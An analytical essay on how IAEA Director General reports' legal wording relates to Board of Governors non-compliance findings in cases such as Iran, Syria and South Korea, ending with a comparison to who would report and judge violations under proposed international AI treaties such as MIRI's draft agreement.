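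The Board's actions on Iran also varied while the wording of the reports stayed similar. Arms Control Law's *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (2012), which is critical of the IAEA, observed that the reports' summaries had used very similar language for about six years, though the language had become more "conclusory" over that time. In those years the Board went long stretches without a resolution but adopted resolutions in 2009, 2011 and 2012.

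This kind of test depends on readers agreeing about which reports were strongly worded, and they often don't. Many Western journalists thought Amano's first report on Iran was blunt, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Judging the Mood at the IAEA* found no "jarring difference" from ElBaradei's more detailed reports of 2008. It warned that arguments about tone belong to "the realm of literary analysis". The table avoids some of this disagreement by recording only the strongest term in each report, which anyone can check, but it leaves out everything else in the report, including reassurances.

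### Had the state corrected the breach?

The Board's decisions correlate much more closely with whether a state was cooperating than with the Director General's wording. Romania, Libya, South Korea and Egypt were all cooperating. The Board told the Security Council about Romania and Libya for information only, and did not report South Korea or Egypt at all. It reported North Korea, Syria and, in both of its cases, Iran, none of which had given inspectors what they asked for.

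The legal terms don't match this division. Blix wrote "non-compliance" about both Romania and North Korea, and ElBaradei wrote "breach" about both Libya and Iran. Libya also had little to fear from the Board's finding. Goldschmidt notes that the United States stopped applying the Iran–Libya Sanctions Act to Libya within weeks, and that by January 2008 Libya had a seat on the Security Council.

The second test was Syria in 2026. After Bashar al-Assad fell, the new authorities helped inspectors answer their remaining questions. On 9 September, the Board decided by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance, the same day it reported Iran to the Council. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, reports that the IAEA had again concluded that the bombed building was "very likely" a reactor. The IAEA had also found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium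 metal in Syria, most of it in fuel rods.

The evidence against the old government was therefore much stronger than in 2011, but the key phrase was the same. Only 17 governors supported the finding that followed the phrase in 2011, while nobody objected to the decision that followed it in 2026. The difference was Syria's conduct, and the resolution's sponsors (Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia) commended Syria for "resolving its non-compliance".

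Under this explanation, the Director General still influences the Board, because the governors learn mainly from him whether a state is cooperating, and cooperation seems to matter most to them. He has more influence when he writes that a country has resolved its issues, or that it refuses to engage, than when he chooses between "breach" and "failure."

### Does the amount of material explain the decisions?

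The Board's chair cited the small quantity of material as a reason to treat South Korea gently. But quantity doesn't explain the Board's decisions in general. The Board described Romania's case as non-compliance even though the amount was similarly tiny, and in Syria inspectors had found only particles at the bombed site by 2011. Goldschmidt's criteria for a serious case, which include long duration, deliberate concealment and a plausible military purpose, fit the Board's findings better than a threshold in grams.

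The best support for the view that the wording mattered comes from comparing Romania and South Korea. Both had worked with milligrams of nuclear material and disclosed it themselves, and neither was an opponent of the Western governments on the Board. The Board reported Romania's case for information after Blix said "non-compliance", but it did not report South Korea's after ElBaradei wrote of "failures".

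The wording may explain why the two cases ended differently, but two other differences could also explain it. Romania's new government wanted its predecessor exposed, while South Korea lobbied hard against being treated like Iran. And by 2004 the dispute over Iran had made "non-compliance" a much more serious charge than it was in 1992. South Korea would probably have found it harder to avoid a finding if ElBaradei had used the word, but the comparison can't establish this.

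### Alliances

Findlay counted the votes on the four findings up to 2011 and saw support fall steadily, from 31 governors on Iraq to 28 on North Korea, 22 on Iran and 17 on Syria. He takes this as evidence that the Board was becoming more politicised. The Director General's language also became milder over this period, from "non-compliance" for Iraq and North Korea to "breaches" for Iran, and in Syria's case it included no word for a violation.

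The four numbers don't show that each milder term reduced support, because almost anything else that changed between 1991 and 2011 would fit them equally well, including the growing divisions among the permanent members of the Security Council. Support was higher again, at 19 votes, for the finding of June 2025, although Grossi did not use the word "breach" about the undeclared sites.

Individual governments often had reasons for their votes that had nothing to do with the report:

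- **Russia and China** voted to report Iran in 2006 and against doing so in 2026. The Financial Tribune, an Iranian newspaper, stresses the contrast with their earlier votes, though they had only abstained on the finding of September 2005.
- **India** abstained in June 2022, on the day Iran's foreign minister began a visit there. WebJosh's *IAEA abstention on Iran in line with India's Russia, non-alignment policy* explains the vote by India's foreign policy.
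- **Pakistan** told the Board in June 2025 that diplomacy was "the only way forward" and praised the nuclear deal of 2015 as a model, according to Dawn.
- **The United States** at first opposed the resolution that its European allies proposed in June 2024. FDD (2024), an American think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, recounts that it voted in favour only after failing to dissuade them.

Iran acted as though votes depended on relations between governments. Iran International reported that before the November 2024 vote, Iran's foreign minister phoned his counterparts in Algeria, Bangladesh, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Pakistan and South Africa.

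Still, alliances don't explain every vote. Of the seventeen governments that sponsored the resolution on Iran in September 2026, eleven had also voted for the finding against Syria in 2011. Lithuania, Luxembourg and Romania had no vote in 2011, but Argentina, Chile and Peru had abstained. Those three may have changed their foreign policies, or they may have found the case against Iran stronger, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

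### When the Board orders the report

The events of 2024 and 2025 look like strong evidence that a report can influence the Board. In May 2025 Grossi delivered his comprehensive assessment, and twelve days later the Board found Iran in non-compliance over failures "as detailed in" it.

But the Board had ordered the assessment itself, in its resolution of November 2024, when it already had much of the case before it. USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* reproduces the resolution, in which the governors noted Grossi's conclusion that some uranium from experiments in 1995–2000 was unaccounted for. The sponsors wanted a fuller and more authoritative statement of problems they knew about, probably because they were considering a finding. On this account, the report was at least as much a result of the plan to act as a cause of the action.

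The votes support this only in part. The governors ordered the report by 19 votes to 3, with 12 abstentions, and made the finding of non-compliance by 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, so Grossi's new conclusions added no votes in favour. But finding a state in non-compliance is a much bigger step than asking for an assessment, and without the report some of the 19 might not have taken it.

The Board can also influence the wording less formally, since the Director General often knows how the governors are likely to react. Grossi began to write "a matter of compliance" only after the Board had found Iran in non-compliance. If Directors General choose words they expect a majority to accept, strong words will tend to come before strong decisions even if the words have no effect.

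### What nine cases can show

Nine cases can disprove a strict rule, because one counterexample is enough. The Syria case shows that the Board can make a finding without a legal term from the Director General, and the 2003 Iran case shows that the word "breach" does not always lead promptly to a finding.

These cases are not enough to estimate how much a term matters on average. Only South Korea and Egypt avoided a finding of non-compliance. ElBaradei reported on them within about three months of each other, both had done small-scale research, both were cooperating, and he called both countries' violations "failures". Because the two cases share all four features, no calculation can separate the effect of the word from the effects of the other three.

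There is data beyond these nine outcomes. Findlay's team counted 197 written reports on individual cases between 1991 and 2015, most of them on Iraq (65), North Korea (57) and Iran (53), and found that 162 of the 197 were publicly available. One of his assistants analysed the texts. Findlay describes how the terms and outcomes compare but does not test statistically whether particular phrases predict votes. Successive reports on one country repeat much of the same text, so such a test would have to treat the 53 reports on Iran as far fewer than 53 independent observations.

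Weichselbraun (2019) used fieldwork at the IAEA to study the seals broken in Iran between 2004 and 2006. Weichselbraun argues that a seal can carry several meanings, even though it appears to show only whether it is intact or broken. The study is qualitative and does not measure any effect on votes, but it suggests that even if a report stated only facts, such as "the state removed the seals", governors would still argue about what the facts meant.

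All these comparisons are also limited to cases that a Director General took to the Board. If he persuaded a state to correct a violation quietly, or decided that a suspicion was too weak to report, the Board did not vote and the case is missing from the table. His discretion could have its largest effect in such cases, and studying the wording of published reports would not reveal it.

What governors said when they voted would be better evidence, but the Board meets in private and few of its records are public. In one public record, from September 2010, Egypt spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Findlay reports that the movement asked Amano to add to his report on Syria an assessment of how Israel's bombing of the site had affected the IAEA's ability to settle the case. The governments that made this request evidently believed that a report's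 contents could help or hurt Syria. Nine months later, eight members of the movement, including India and South Africa, abstained in the vote on the finding against Syria.

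## Is the Director General acting as a judge, and should the role be limited?

The Director General does some of a judge's work. He applies a legal text to facts, and a state can suffer for what he concludes. One could therefore call him "quasi-judicial", a term for officials who do this outside a court. But he also runs the investigation, negotiates with the state he is reporting on, and owes his job to governments that take sides in the case.

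### Six marks of a judge

The Director General applies rules to facts whenever he writes that a state "breached" its agreement or acted "contrary to its legal obligations". Specialists disagree about how much he is alleging. Carlson, in *Defining Noncompliance*, treats non-compliance with a safeguards agreement as a violation of Article III of the NPT, the duty to accept safeguards, and possibly of Article II, the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. In *IAEA Legal Standards*, a debate with Ford and Persbo about whether the IAEA held Iran to the proper legal standards, Joyner argues that non-compliance is not in itself a breach of the NPT, since it can consist of minor accounting mistakes. If Carlson is right, a Director General who alleges non-compliance is also passing judgment under the NPT, to which the IAEA is not a party.

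A court applies a standard of proof, but neither the Statute nor the model agreement sets one for the Director General's reports. Amano called a building "very likely" a reactor and a set of documents "overall, credible", while Blix accused North Korea only of refusals he could prove from its own telexes. Each choice is defensible, but a state cannot know in advance how much evidence will lead to an adverse report.

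In the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*, Jenkins, the former British governor, tried to infer the threshold from past cases. The Safeguards Department seems to have singled out violations that made the agreement impracticable to apply, indicated actual or possible diversion, or were signs of a possible interest in weapons. The department may have written guidelines on this, but Findlay found no current or former official who could confirm it.

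The state does get a hearing. In *The Politics of Safeguards*, a panel discussion (Grossi, Khlopkov and Rockwood, 2015), Rockwood said that when the staff see something they don't understand, one of the first things they do is ask the country to help explain it. The state can also answer once the report is out. In 2007 the IAEA circulated to the Board a letter in which Iran's ambassador denied that the inspectors had found any non-compliance. Iran also replied in writing to the comprehensive report of May 2025, complaining that Grossi had acknowledged but understated its cooperation. Under paragraph 21 of the model agreement, a state can ask the Board to consider any question about how to interpret or apply the agreement, and can take part in the discussion.

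This hearing has two weaknesses. The Director General does not have to answer the state's reply, and the IAEA never officially rebutted Iran's claim of 2007. The state also may not see the intelligence against it. Findlay thinks an accused state is "quite rightly" concerned to receive as much of the case as possible, but that the IAEA cannot release everything because this could expose a government's methods or endanger an informant's life.

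The Director General usually gives more reasons for his conclusions than the Board does, although he only reports on a case and the Board decides it. His reports normally describe what the inspectors asked for, what the state answered and what remains open, sometimes with maps and diagrams. Jenkins concedes that the Board does not explicitly state its reasons for making or withholding a finding. But Directors General rarely explain their choice of terms. ElBaradei gave no reason for calling South Korea's failures a matter of "serious concern" and Egypt's only a matter of "concern".

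A state cannot appeal against a report. The closest alternative is arbitration under paragraph 22 of the model agreement, which lets either the state or the IAEA take a dispute to three arbitrators. Each side names one, and those two choose the third. Their decision is binding, but they may not review a Board finding under paragraph 19. The clause doesn't mention the Director General's reports. On its wording, a state could probably ask the arbitrators whether its agreement required it to do something, such as send the design of a new plant early. If they said no, any report that called the omission a violation would be much less persuasive, but it would not be annulled.

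The Board can also demand urgent action under paragraph 18 without waiting for the outcome of any arbitration the state has started. Findlay cites Michael Rosenthal's explanation that states could otherwise "use the lengthy dispute resolution process to avoid taking action". The bar on reviewing findings may not cover those made under Article XII.C of the Statute, because it mentions only paragraph 19. This gives the Board a practical reason to cite both provisions, as it did against North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2025.

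Alvira separates the technical work of the Secretariat from the political process in the Board, and warns that mixing the two damages the IAEA's credibility. Alvira is right about who decides, but understates how much legal reasoning a report contains. Rockwood was more candid on the panel, saying that unless governments want a purely numerical system, they will have to trust the Secretariat "to exercise some judgement", and that they have a right to know how it does so. The Director General is closest to an investigating official who also drafts the charge. He reasons from rules and hears the accused state, but he has been given no standard of proof, and nobody outside his own organisation checks his conclusions before the Board acts on them.

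### How independent is he?

A judge should not depend on the parties for reappointment. The Director General serves four-year terms and seeks each new one from the Board that acts on his reports. Governments have tried to use this dependence. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for ElBaradei, but gave up when few other governments would join it. Four years later it backed Amano, partly because it expected him to be tougher on Iran. Such pressure can fail, as it did with ElBaradei, who was arguing privately against a finding on Iran within months of his reappointment.

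Few Directors General could have judged the technical evidence alone. Of the five who had held the post by 2015, only Sigvard Eklund was a nuclear scientist, and Findlay notes that none was an expert on safeguards. They had to rely on their staff, and ElBaradei's critics complained that he did not rely on his enough. Tariq Rauf, who worked in external relations under ElBaradei, told Findlay that ElBaradei never substantially altered a report. According to Rauf, he made the Safeguards Department justify its recommendations and sometimes suggested waiting until a situation was clearer. This would be good practice in a judge, but Rauf came from the part of the Secretariat that critics blamed for softening the reports, so his account is not neutral either.

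The Director General also depends on governments for some of his evidence. Anton Khlopkov, a Russian analyst who sat on the 2015 panel with Rockwood, said his own files on Iran, all from open sources, held more information than Amano's report of November 2011. He said he knew of two countries that had supplied material for that report while holding other material back. He didn't name them, so nobody can check the claim. Rockwood replied that very little of the information the IAEA uses is intelligence, and that the IAEA had discovered in 2003 that some of what it had received was fake.

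Rockwood's answer deals with forgery, but Khlopkov was worried that governments would share documents selectively. Inspectors can test whether a document is genuine, but they cannot test for what a government has withheld. Jenkins's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* cites a critique by Rauf and Robert Kelley, who worked in the Safeguards Department. They call the IAEA's lack of a transparent process for material supplied by governments a "structural weakness". In many courts, the accused could demand that the other side disclose what it has. The IAEA cannot make a government do that, though the Director General could at least tell the governors how many states supplied the evidence for each claim.

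### A candidate for Secretary-General

In 2026 Grossi ran for UN Secretary-General while still reporting on Iran. To win the Security Council's recommendation, a candidate needs at least nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members, as Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) explains. Of those five, the United States, Britain and France sponsored the September resolution that reported Iran to the Council, while Russia and China voted against it. Grossi briefed the Council on Iran in October, in the same weeks that its members were holding straw polls on him, and his November report on Iran came out a week before the ninth poll.

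This is a conflict of interest even if it never influenced the wording of his reports. Iran already distrusted him. According to RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, Iran claimed that his 2025 report was politically motivated and had given impetus to the attacks. Grossi has publicly answered accusations of bias by saying that the IAEA has "no double or triple standards". He said this about attacks on nuclear plants, and it does not address the fact that, as a candidate, he was reporting to people whose votes he needed.

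A better defence is that the permanent members wanted opposite things. If Grossi had hardened a report to please the United States, he would have risked a Russian or Chinese veto of his candidacy, and a milder report could have led to an American one. A candidate who needed all five would be tempted to write vaguely. Grossi was not vague in the autumn of 2026, when he wrote of "serious proliferation concern" and singled out the uninspected plant at Isfahan. But he also encouraged "technical and gradual measures", and a suspicious reader could take the two together as an attempt to satisfy everyone.

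Judges normally step aside when they appear to have a conflict of interest, because outsiders can't tell from the text of a judgment what its author hoped for. Grossi could have left the Iran reports to a deputy during the campaign. That would have caused real difficulty, because he was also the IAEA's main negotiator with Iran, and the country was at war that year.

By 4 December 2026 the race had not ended, but Grossi's chances looked poor. He had been second in the fifth straw poll in early October, according to Skai.gr's *Χωρίς ξεκάθαρο φαβορί η διαδικασία για τον νέο Γενικό Γραμματέα του ΟΗΕ* (2026). In the tenth, on 30 November, seven members encouraged him and eight discouraged him, including three permanent members (ABC News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026). Three permanent members had also discouraged him in the ninth poll, according to Reuters' *Two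 Veto-Wielding Powers Reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN Chief in Poll* (2026).

The ballots are secret, but at least one Western permanent member must have opposed him, even if Russia and China were two of the three that did. If he tried to earn Western support through his reports on Iran, it did not work.

### Proposals to limit his discretion

ElBaradei's reports on Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt prompted most of the reform proposals, because he used different terms for what his lawyers considered the same thing. The reformers disagree about whether to change what the Director General writes, give the Board a test to apply, or do neither.

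Goldschmidt proposes treating every special report as one of non-compliance unless it states otherwise. He bases this on the premises that "breach" and "non-compliance" are synonyms and that a Director General sends the Board a special report on one state only when something serious has happened. The Board could still decide that the circumstances did not warrant a finding. As an example of an exception, Goldschmidt suggests that ElBaradei could have written in 2008 that his report on Syria concerned a possible case of non-compliance, which the IAEA had to verify without further delay.

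Goldschmidt himself raises the best objection. If every special report counts as an accusation, the Secretariat may avoid sending one and put serious breaches in the annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which has less detail. He thinks this is very unlikely, because the Secretariat could not risk being caught covering up a weapons programme. Egypt is a counterexample, since the Secretariat reported the uranium particles at Inshas only in the annual report.

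His other, better answer is that an accusation need not hurt a state that cooperates. Libya cooperated, and the Board reported it to the Security Council for information only. But Goldschmidt has also proposed that the Council adopt a standing rule obliging any non-compliant state that does not fully cooperate to suspend enrichment and reprocessing. Under such a rule, the label would hurt an uncooperative state much more, and the Director General would have a stronger reason to write that a case was not one of non-compliance. Goldschmidt also wanted the Board to retroactively find South Korea and Egypt non-compliant. Findlay thinks nobody involved would want to reopen those cases, and that doing so "smacks of double jeopardy".

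For Carlson, the trouble is the missing test. The Statute sends non-compliance to the Security Council, so the term must mean a serious violation, and the Board needs an agreed way to recognise one. Findlay reproduces the questions that Carlson would have it ask:

- Has the state diverted nuclear material to weapons, or to unknown purposes that could include weapons?
- Do the undeclared activities involve enrichment or reprocessing, and are the quantities significant or likely to become so?
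- Is there a systematic pattern of breaches that might belong to a weapons programme?
- Is the state obstructing inspectors so that they cannot exclude diversion?
- What is the state's overall record?

Findlay calls these questions sound but expects an accused state to dispute "significant", "systematic pattern", "obstructed" and several other words in them. In South Korea's case, the enrichment and the refusals of access count against the state, but the tiny quantity of material counts in its favour, so a governor could answer every question honestly and find the state either compliant or non-compliant.

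Still, judges routinely work with words like "reasonable". A government that lost an argument about whether its breaches formed a pattern would at least know what the argument was about, and the Director General would know which facts his report had to contain. The idea also has supporters who disagree about most other things. The British government said in 2009 that it wanted a common understanding of the term, and Khlopkov asked for criteria that every country could understand from the beginning.

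Jenkins disagrees with his own former government. Besides worrying that a majority could use a precise definition to excuse a dangerous case, he argues in the Arms Control Association article that governments are unlikely to agree on one, since all the leading Board members had shown between 2003 and 2005 that they valued their flexibility. He also thinks a definition is unnecessary, because the Board's record is good. The five cases it had reported to the Security Council when he wrote had five features in common:

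- The undeclared work was related to making fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs.
- The state had kept nuclear material out of safeguards or diverted it.
- It had pursued a policy of concealment.
- It had acted deliberately.
- There were at least grounds to suspect that it wanted the capacity to build weapons.

Governors could therefore treat past cases somewhat as a court treats case law, for guidance that does not bind them.

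The strongest reply is that precedent depends on reasons, and the Board doesn't publish any. Jenkins suggests looking for them in the opening paragraphs of its resolutions and the records of its debates. But few of those records are public, and each government can read its own reasons into a vote. Bad decisions would become precedents too. The Board excused South Korea after accepting the government's assurance that it had not known about the experiments, and any state with a secret laboratory could give the same assurance. Jenkins admits that a Board finding in that case would have helped the system.

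Jenkins also considers making the Director General the judge outright. Someone who does not represent a government might be more neutral than 35 people who do. He rejects the idea because ElBaradei, as Director General, would almost certainly not have found Iran non-compliant in 2005. That is weak evidence against giving the power to the office, since another Director General might have made the finding two years earlier. A better reason is that a single official who lacks security of tenure, and whose decisions cannot be appealed, should not have the final word on a question that can lead to sanctions.

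In 2009, a commission led by the former foreign ministers Gareth Evans of Australia and Yoriko Kawaguchi of Japan criticised the IAEA's standard of proof. It concluded that the IAEA should apply technical criteria consistently and leave the political consequences to the Security Council. The commission observed that a finding of non-compliance almost inevitably has both technical and political dimensions, but it believed that fear of the consequences had delayed the finding on Iran by three years and put the IAEA's credibility at risk.

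Jenkins corrects the length of the delay to less than two years, counting from November 2003. He also argues that the Statute requires the Board to make a political judgment, because under Article III.B.4 the IAEA must notify the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence, so the Board has to decide whether a case affects peace and security. Findlay adds that governors in Vienna know more about safeguards than their colleagues in New York.

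These replies are convincing about the Board, which consists of governments and will act as governments do. They are less convincing about the Director General, and Findlay notes that the commission did not specify which of the two it meant when it complained about the standard of proof. A Director General could follow the commission's advice by writing what happened, how sure he is and which obligation it concerns, without adjusting his words to what the Board might do next. But he could not report only the bare facts. Blix tried that only once, in a report to the Security Council in the earliest days of the Iraq case, which listed evidence without assessing compliance. Findlay thinks this quickly proved inadequate, because the people with the expertise to interpret the evidence had declined to do so.

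Findlay would change the least. Every case so far has been different, and he expects any definition to fail in the ambiguous cases where people need it most. He also thinks a political verdict should come from a politically accountable body. He would therefore let the Director General choose his own words and leave the judgment to the Board. He calls standardising words such as "breach" and "serious concern" a "pointless exercise". But he wants the Board to report all serious cases to the Council, at least for information, so he is closer to Goldschmidt than their argument suggests.

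The two freedoms Findlay describes are not equal. The governors decide by a vote that everyone can count, while the Director General decides in his office, and the governors may never know if he leaves something out. Findlay partly meets this objection by asking the IAEA to publish the annual reports and to develop standard phrases for how credible its information is. This combination seems better than any of the stricter proposals, because the standard phrases would help governors judge how far to rely on a claim, and the Board would still decide the legal verdict. But Findlay's plan does not require a Director General who writes "failure" about one state and "breach" about another to explain why, and it should.

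### Who may declare a state back in compliance?

Neither the Statute nor the model agreement provides a procedure for deciding that a state has returned to compliance. Normally the Secretariat just lists the state among the compliant ones in the next annual report. Findlay found that by 2015 the Secretariat had never formally determined that a state had returned to full compliance. For Romania and South Korea, the Secretariat told the Board about the corrective steps, and the Board accepted its advice without a resolution closing the case.

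In 2008 the United States feared that ElBaradei would announce on his own authority that Iran was back in compliance. Findlay considers such an announcement highly unlikely, because ElBaradei avoided even the word "non-compliance". But the Americans had reason to care who made such announcements. They had earlier opposed closing Iraq's nuclear file, because closing it would have made it harder to get the Security Council to approve an invasion.

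According to Findlay, who relies on a leaked American cable, they arranged for the Board to adopt a resolution on Libya that would set a precedent for the decision to belong to the Board, not the Director General. On 24 September 2008 the Board welcomed Libya's full cooperation and supported a return to routine inspections. But it did not explicitly say that Libya was in compliance, and it relied on ElBaradei's conclusion that the issues were "no longer outstanding at this stage".

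In 2009, American diplomats cited the Libyan precedent when they discussed with the Secretariat how to clear Iraq. The Board never adopted a finding on Iraq, and the case ended with a letter from the Director General to the Security Council.

The Board's decision on Syria in September 2026 appears to be the first in which it plainly declared a state no longer in non-compliance. The Board again needed the Secretariat's account of what Syria had done, as Findlay had predicted in writing that the Board cannot "simply pluck a conclusion out of mid-air". The Secretariat also tries to find out beforehand how far the governors want to go. A majority of the Board will find it hard to keep a state under suspicion if the Director General writes that nothing is outstanding, but he can delay the state's return to good standing for years by leaving one question open.

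## Who would report and who would judge in the proposed AI agencies?

No international agency inspects AI development yet, so any comparison with the IAEA's head has to rely on proposals. The comparison became popular in 2023. That May, the leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), with powers to inspect systems and test whether they met safety standards. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also supported the idea that year. But according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which proposed its own treaty, there had been "few attempts to draft concrete proposals". By March 2025 there were enough for Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) to review where they agreed and disagreed in *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

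Most of these proposals cover what to restrict in much more detail than who would declare a state in violation. The main exception is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles, each with a commentary. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that bans the largest AI training runs, tracks AI chips and restricts research that could lead to superintelligence. The draft is an illustration, and its drafters admit that the political will for it does not exist. They repeated this in the conference version (2026), published in July. MIRI's *Summary*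 (2026) still presented the text in May as one example of such an agreement.

Two bodies would run the coalition. The Coalition Technical Body would resemble the IAEA's Secretariat, and its head would also be called the Director-General. The Executive Council would appoint the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall them. Scher and colleagues say the Council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", by which they must mean the IAEA's Board, since the NPT has none. The resemblance is loose, because the Council would start with only two members, the United States and China.

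The main limits are numbers. They count the calculations used to train a model, known as floating-point operations or FLOP:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or use more than 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing one.
- A state must report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
- Nobody may keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a type of Nvidia AI chip) outside a monitored facility.

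A cluster of 16 H100s performs at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate it would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only about a week to reach 10^22. So a state could pass the reporting threshold on unmonitored chips, and the technical body would depend on the state, a spy or a whistleblower to find out.

Evidence would come mainly from the member states. Scher and colleagues expect the states' intelligence services to do most of the searching and the technical body to collect what they find. American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers and serve as auditors inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could report to the technical body in confidence, and member states would have to offer them asylum. At the IAEA, by contrast, intelligence from governments supplements what the agency's own inspectors find.

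### From a suspicion to a finding

Suppose one member state suspects that another is hiding a data centre. Under Articles X and XI of the draft, the case would go like this:

1. The suspicious state notifies the other, and shares its concern with the head of the technical body and the Executive Council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain.
2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council to adjudicate. It can also request a "challenge inspection" of the site, which needs "credible information" and the consent of every Council member.
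3. The accused state must open the site within 24 hours. Both it and the accuser have to approve the inspectors.
4. The inspectors give the Council the information that is relevant to the agreement.
5. If the Council "determines there was a violation", it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber operations to military strikes.

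The accusation therefore comes from a government. The head of the technical body receives a copy, and his staff keep the lists of approved inspectors. The Council may also ask the staff to compile documents and recommend a solution. The procedure does not require the head to say whether the accused state broke the agreement.

Article XI does not specify the vote needed for a finding. Under Article III, "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus", and without it "the proposed changes are not adopted". The word "changes" suggests that the drafters had new rules in mind rather than verdicts, and they do not define "proactive". But a decision to declare a violation and seize a state's chips is proactive in any ordinary sense, so the consensus rule probably applies.

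If it does, either the United States or China could block a finding against itself, because neither article bars an accused member from voting. Under the IAEA Board's majority rule, Iraq could vote against the 1991 finding but could not block it.

The standard clearly defines a violation but is vague about how to prove one. A training run above 10^24 FLOP is a violation unless the technical body has authorised an exception. This is stricter than the IAEA's significant quantity, which is not a test for a breach. Article II also removes the need to prove what the state intended, because unauthorised development that exceeds the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The closest equivalent in nuclear safeguards is diversion "for purposes unknown".

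But Article XI sets no standard for how sure the Council must be that the run took place. It also has no counterpart to the "not able to verify" clause in paragraph 19. A state that refuses an inspection would violate the duty to grant access. If inspectors got in but could not tell what the chips had been doing, the Council would have to infer a violation or drop the matter.

### Force without a finding

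A state may also act before the Council decides. Article XII allows any member to take Protective Actions where there is "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the agreement. Other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, should normally come first, except in emergencies.

The state that acts must publish a statement identifying the activities it is targeting and setting the conditions for stopping. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can treat it as a violation if it was unnecessary or disproportionate. The attacker would therefore accuse, judge and punish, and its statement would be the first public account of what the accused had done.

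Scher and colleagues defend Article XII by arguing that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty says, and that clear terms make misuse less likely. They hope that the short deadlines in Article XI will persuade states to wait for a ruling. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for Protective Actions. But the IAEA Board had made a finding the day before the strikes began, based on a report by Grossi, and Article XII would not require a finding or a report.

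The action must end once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activities have stopped. The draft does not specify which body issues this certificate, and the IAEA's founders left a similar gap.

### Does the head have to report a violation?

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute uses "shall" for both the inspectors and the Director General. MIRI's draft has several reporting clauses, but they work differently.

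| Article | Who acts | Key words | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | A state that discovers a training run above the limits | "must report this training run" | The existence of the run |
| IX | Not named, but probably the research division of the technical body | "will be compiled into reports for the Executive Council" | What interviews and audits of researchers turn up |
| X | Inspectors at a suspected site | "only what information is pertinent" | Findings from the visit |
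| X | The technical body | "does not filter or withhold information" | Everything it receives or generates, to the United States and China |
| XI | The technical body, if the Council asks | "recommend resolution measures" | Documents and advice |
| XIII | The technical body, if its head thinks it necessary | "may share detailed information with Parties or the public" | Details relevant to the risk of human extinction |

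The verbs probably differ less in legal force than in wording. Scher and colleagues often use the present tense where a treaty lawyer would write "shall". They use it even for the central ban, under which each party "does not develop" superintelligence, so they evidently mean "provides" and "does not filter" to be binding too.

A more important difference is what the staff must report. IAEA inspectors must report "non-compliance", which is a conclusion about a state's conduct, while MIRI's technical body must hand over information. No clause in the articles on governance, inspections and disputes requires its head to tell the Council that a state has committed a violation, or to choose a word for what the state did. The only reporting decision expressly left to the head is in Article XIII, which lets him publish details if he "deems" this necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

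The ban on filtering is stricter than anything in the IAEA's rules, and it would have prevented several of the omissions that critics faulted ElBaradei and Amano for. But it protects only the United States and China. If the Council later admitted India, for example, the technical body would have to give India's representative the compiled reports, but not all the information behind them. Inspectors are also supposed to leave out sensitive information that is not "pertinent", so someone still selects the evidence before the technical body receives it.

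The Council also has no duty to inform the Security Council. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its executive council to bring urgent and serious cases to the UN, and they say that recommendations under their agreement "may be similarly escalated". The draft only permits this step, so the IAEA's long dispute over "shall report" and "may" would not arise.

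Although the head wouldn't have to accuse anyone, some of his judgments would take effect at once, whereas an IAEA Director General who writes "serious concern" has no power to stop anything. If inaction posed a security risk, the head could change the training limits, the permitted size of a cluster or the boundaries of forbidden research for thirty days without asking the Council. His staff could also order a pause in training when monitoring revealed "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour. The clause doesn't define "worrisome". A single Council member could veto these decisions, but only after the head had made them.

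Scher and colleagues also describe what they call a hypothetical path to such an agreement, in stages. In the early stages, the United States and China would exchange confidential disclosures about their most important AI systems and notify each other of large training runs. Each state would report on itself, and no agency would exist to judge the reports until the fourth stage. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI advises governments against taking smaller steps first, because it thinks the situation is already out of hand.

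### Experts or a tribunal as the judge

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues recommend, would give the main decision to technical experts. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes it as a plan to pause AI when "AI safety institutes determine that its risks" have become unacceptable. These institutes are public bodies that test advanced models, so they would both gather the evidence and judge it.

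That conclusion would be about the danger of the technology, so a pause could follow even if every state had kept every rule. The institutes would thus make an evaluation with legal consequences, which only the Board can do at the IAEA. "Unacceptable" is also harder to apply than "breach", because two institutes could agree on all their test results and disagree about how much risk people should accept. The treaty would still need somebody to decide separately whether a state had ignored the pause.

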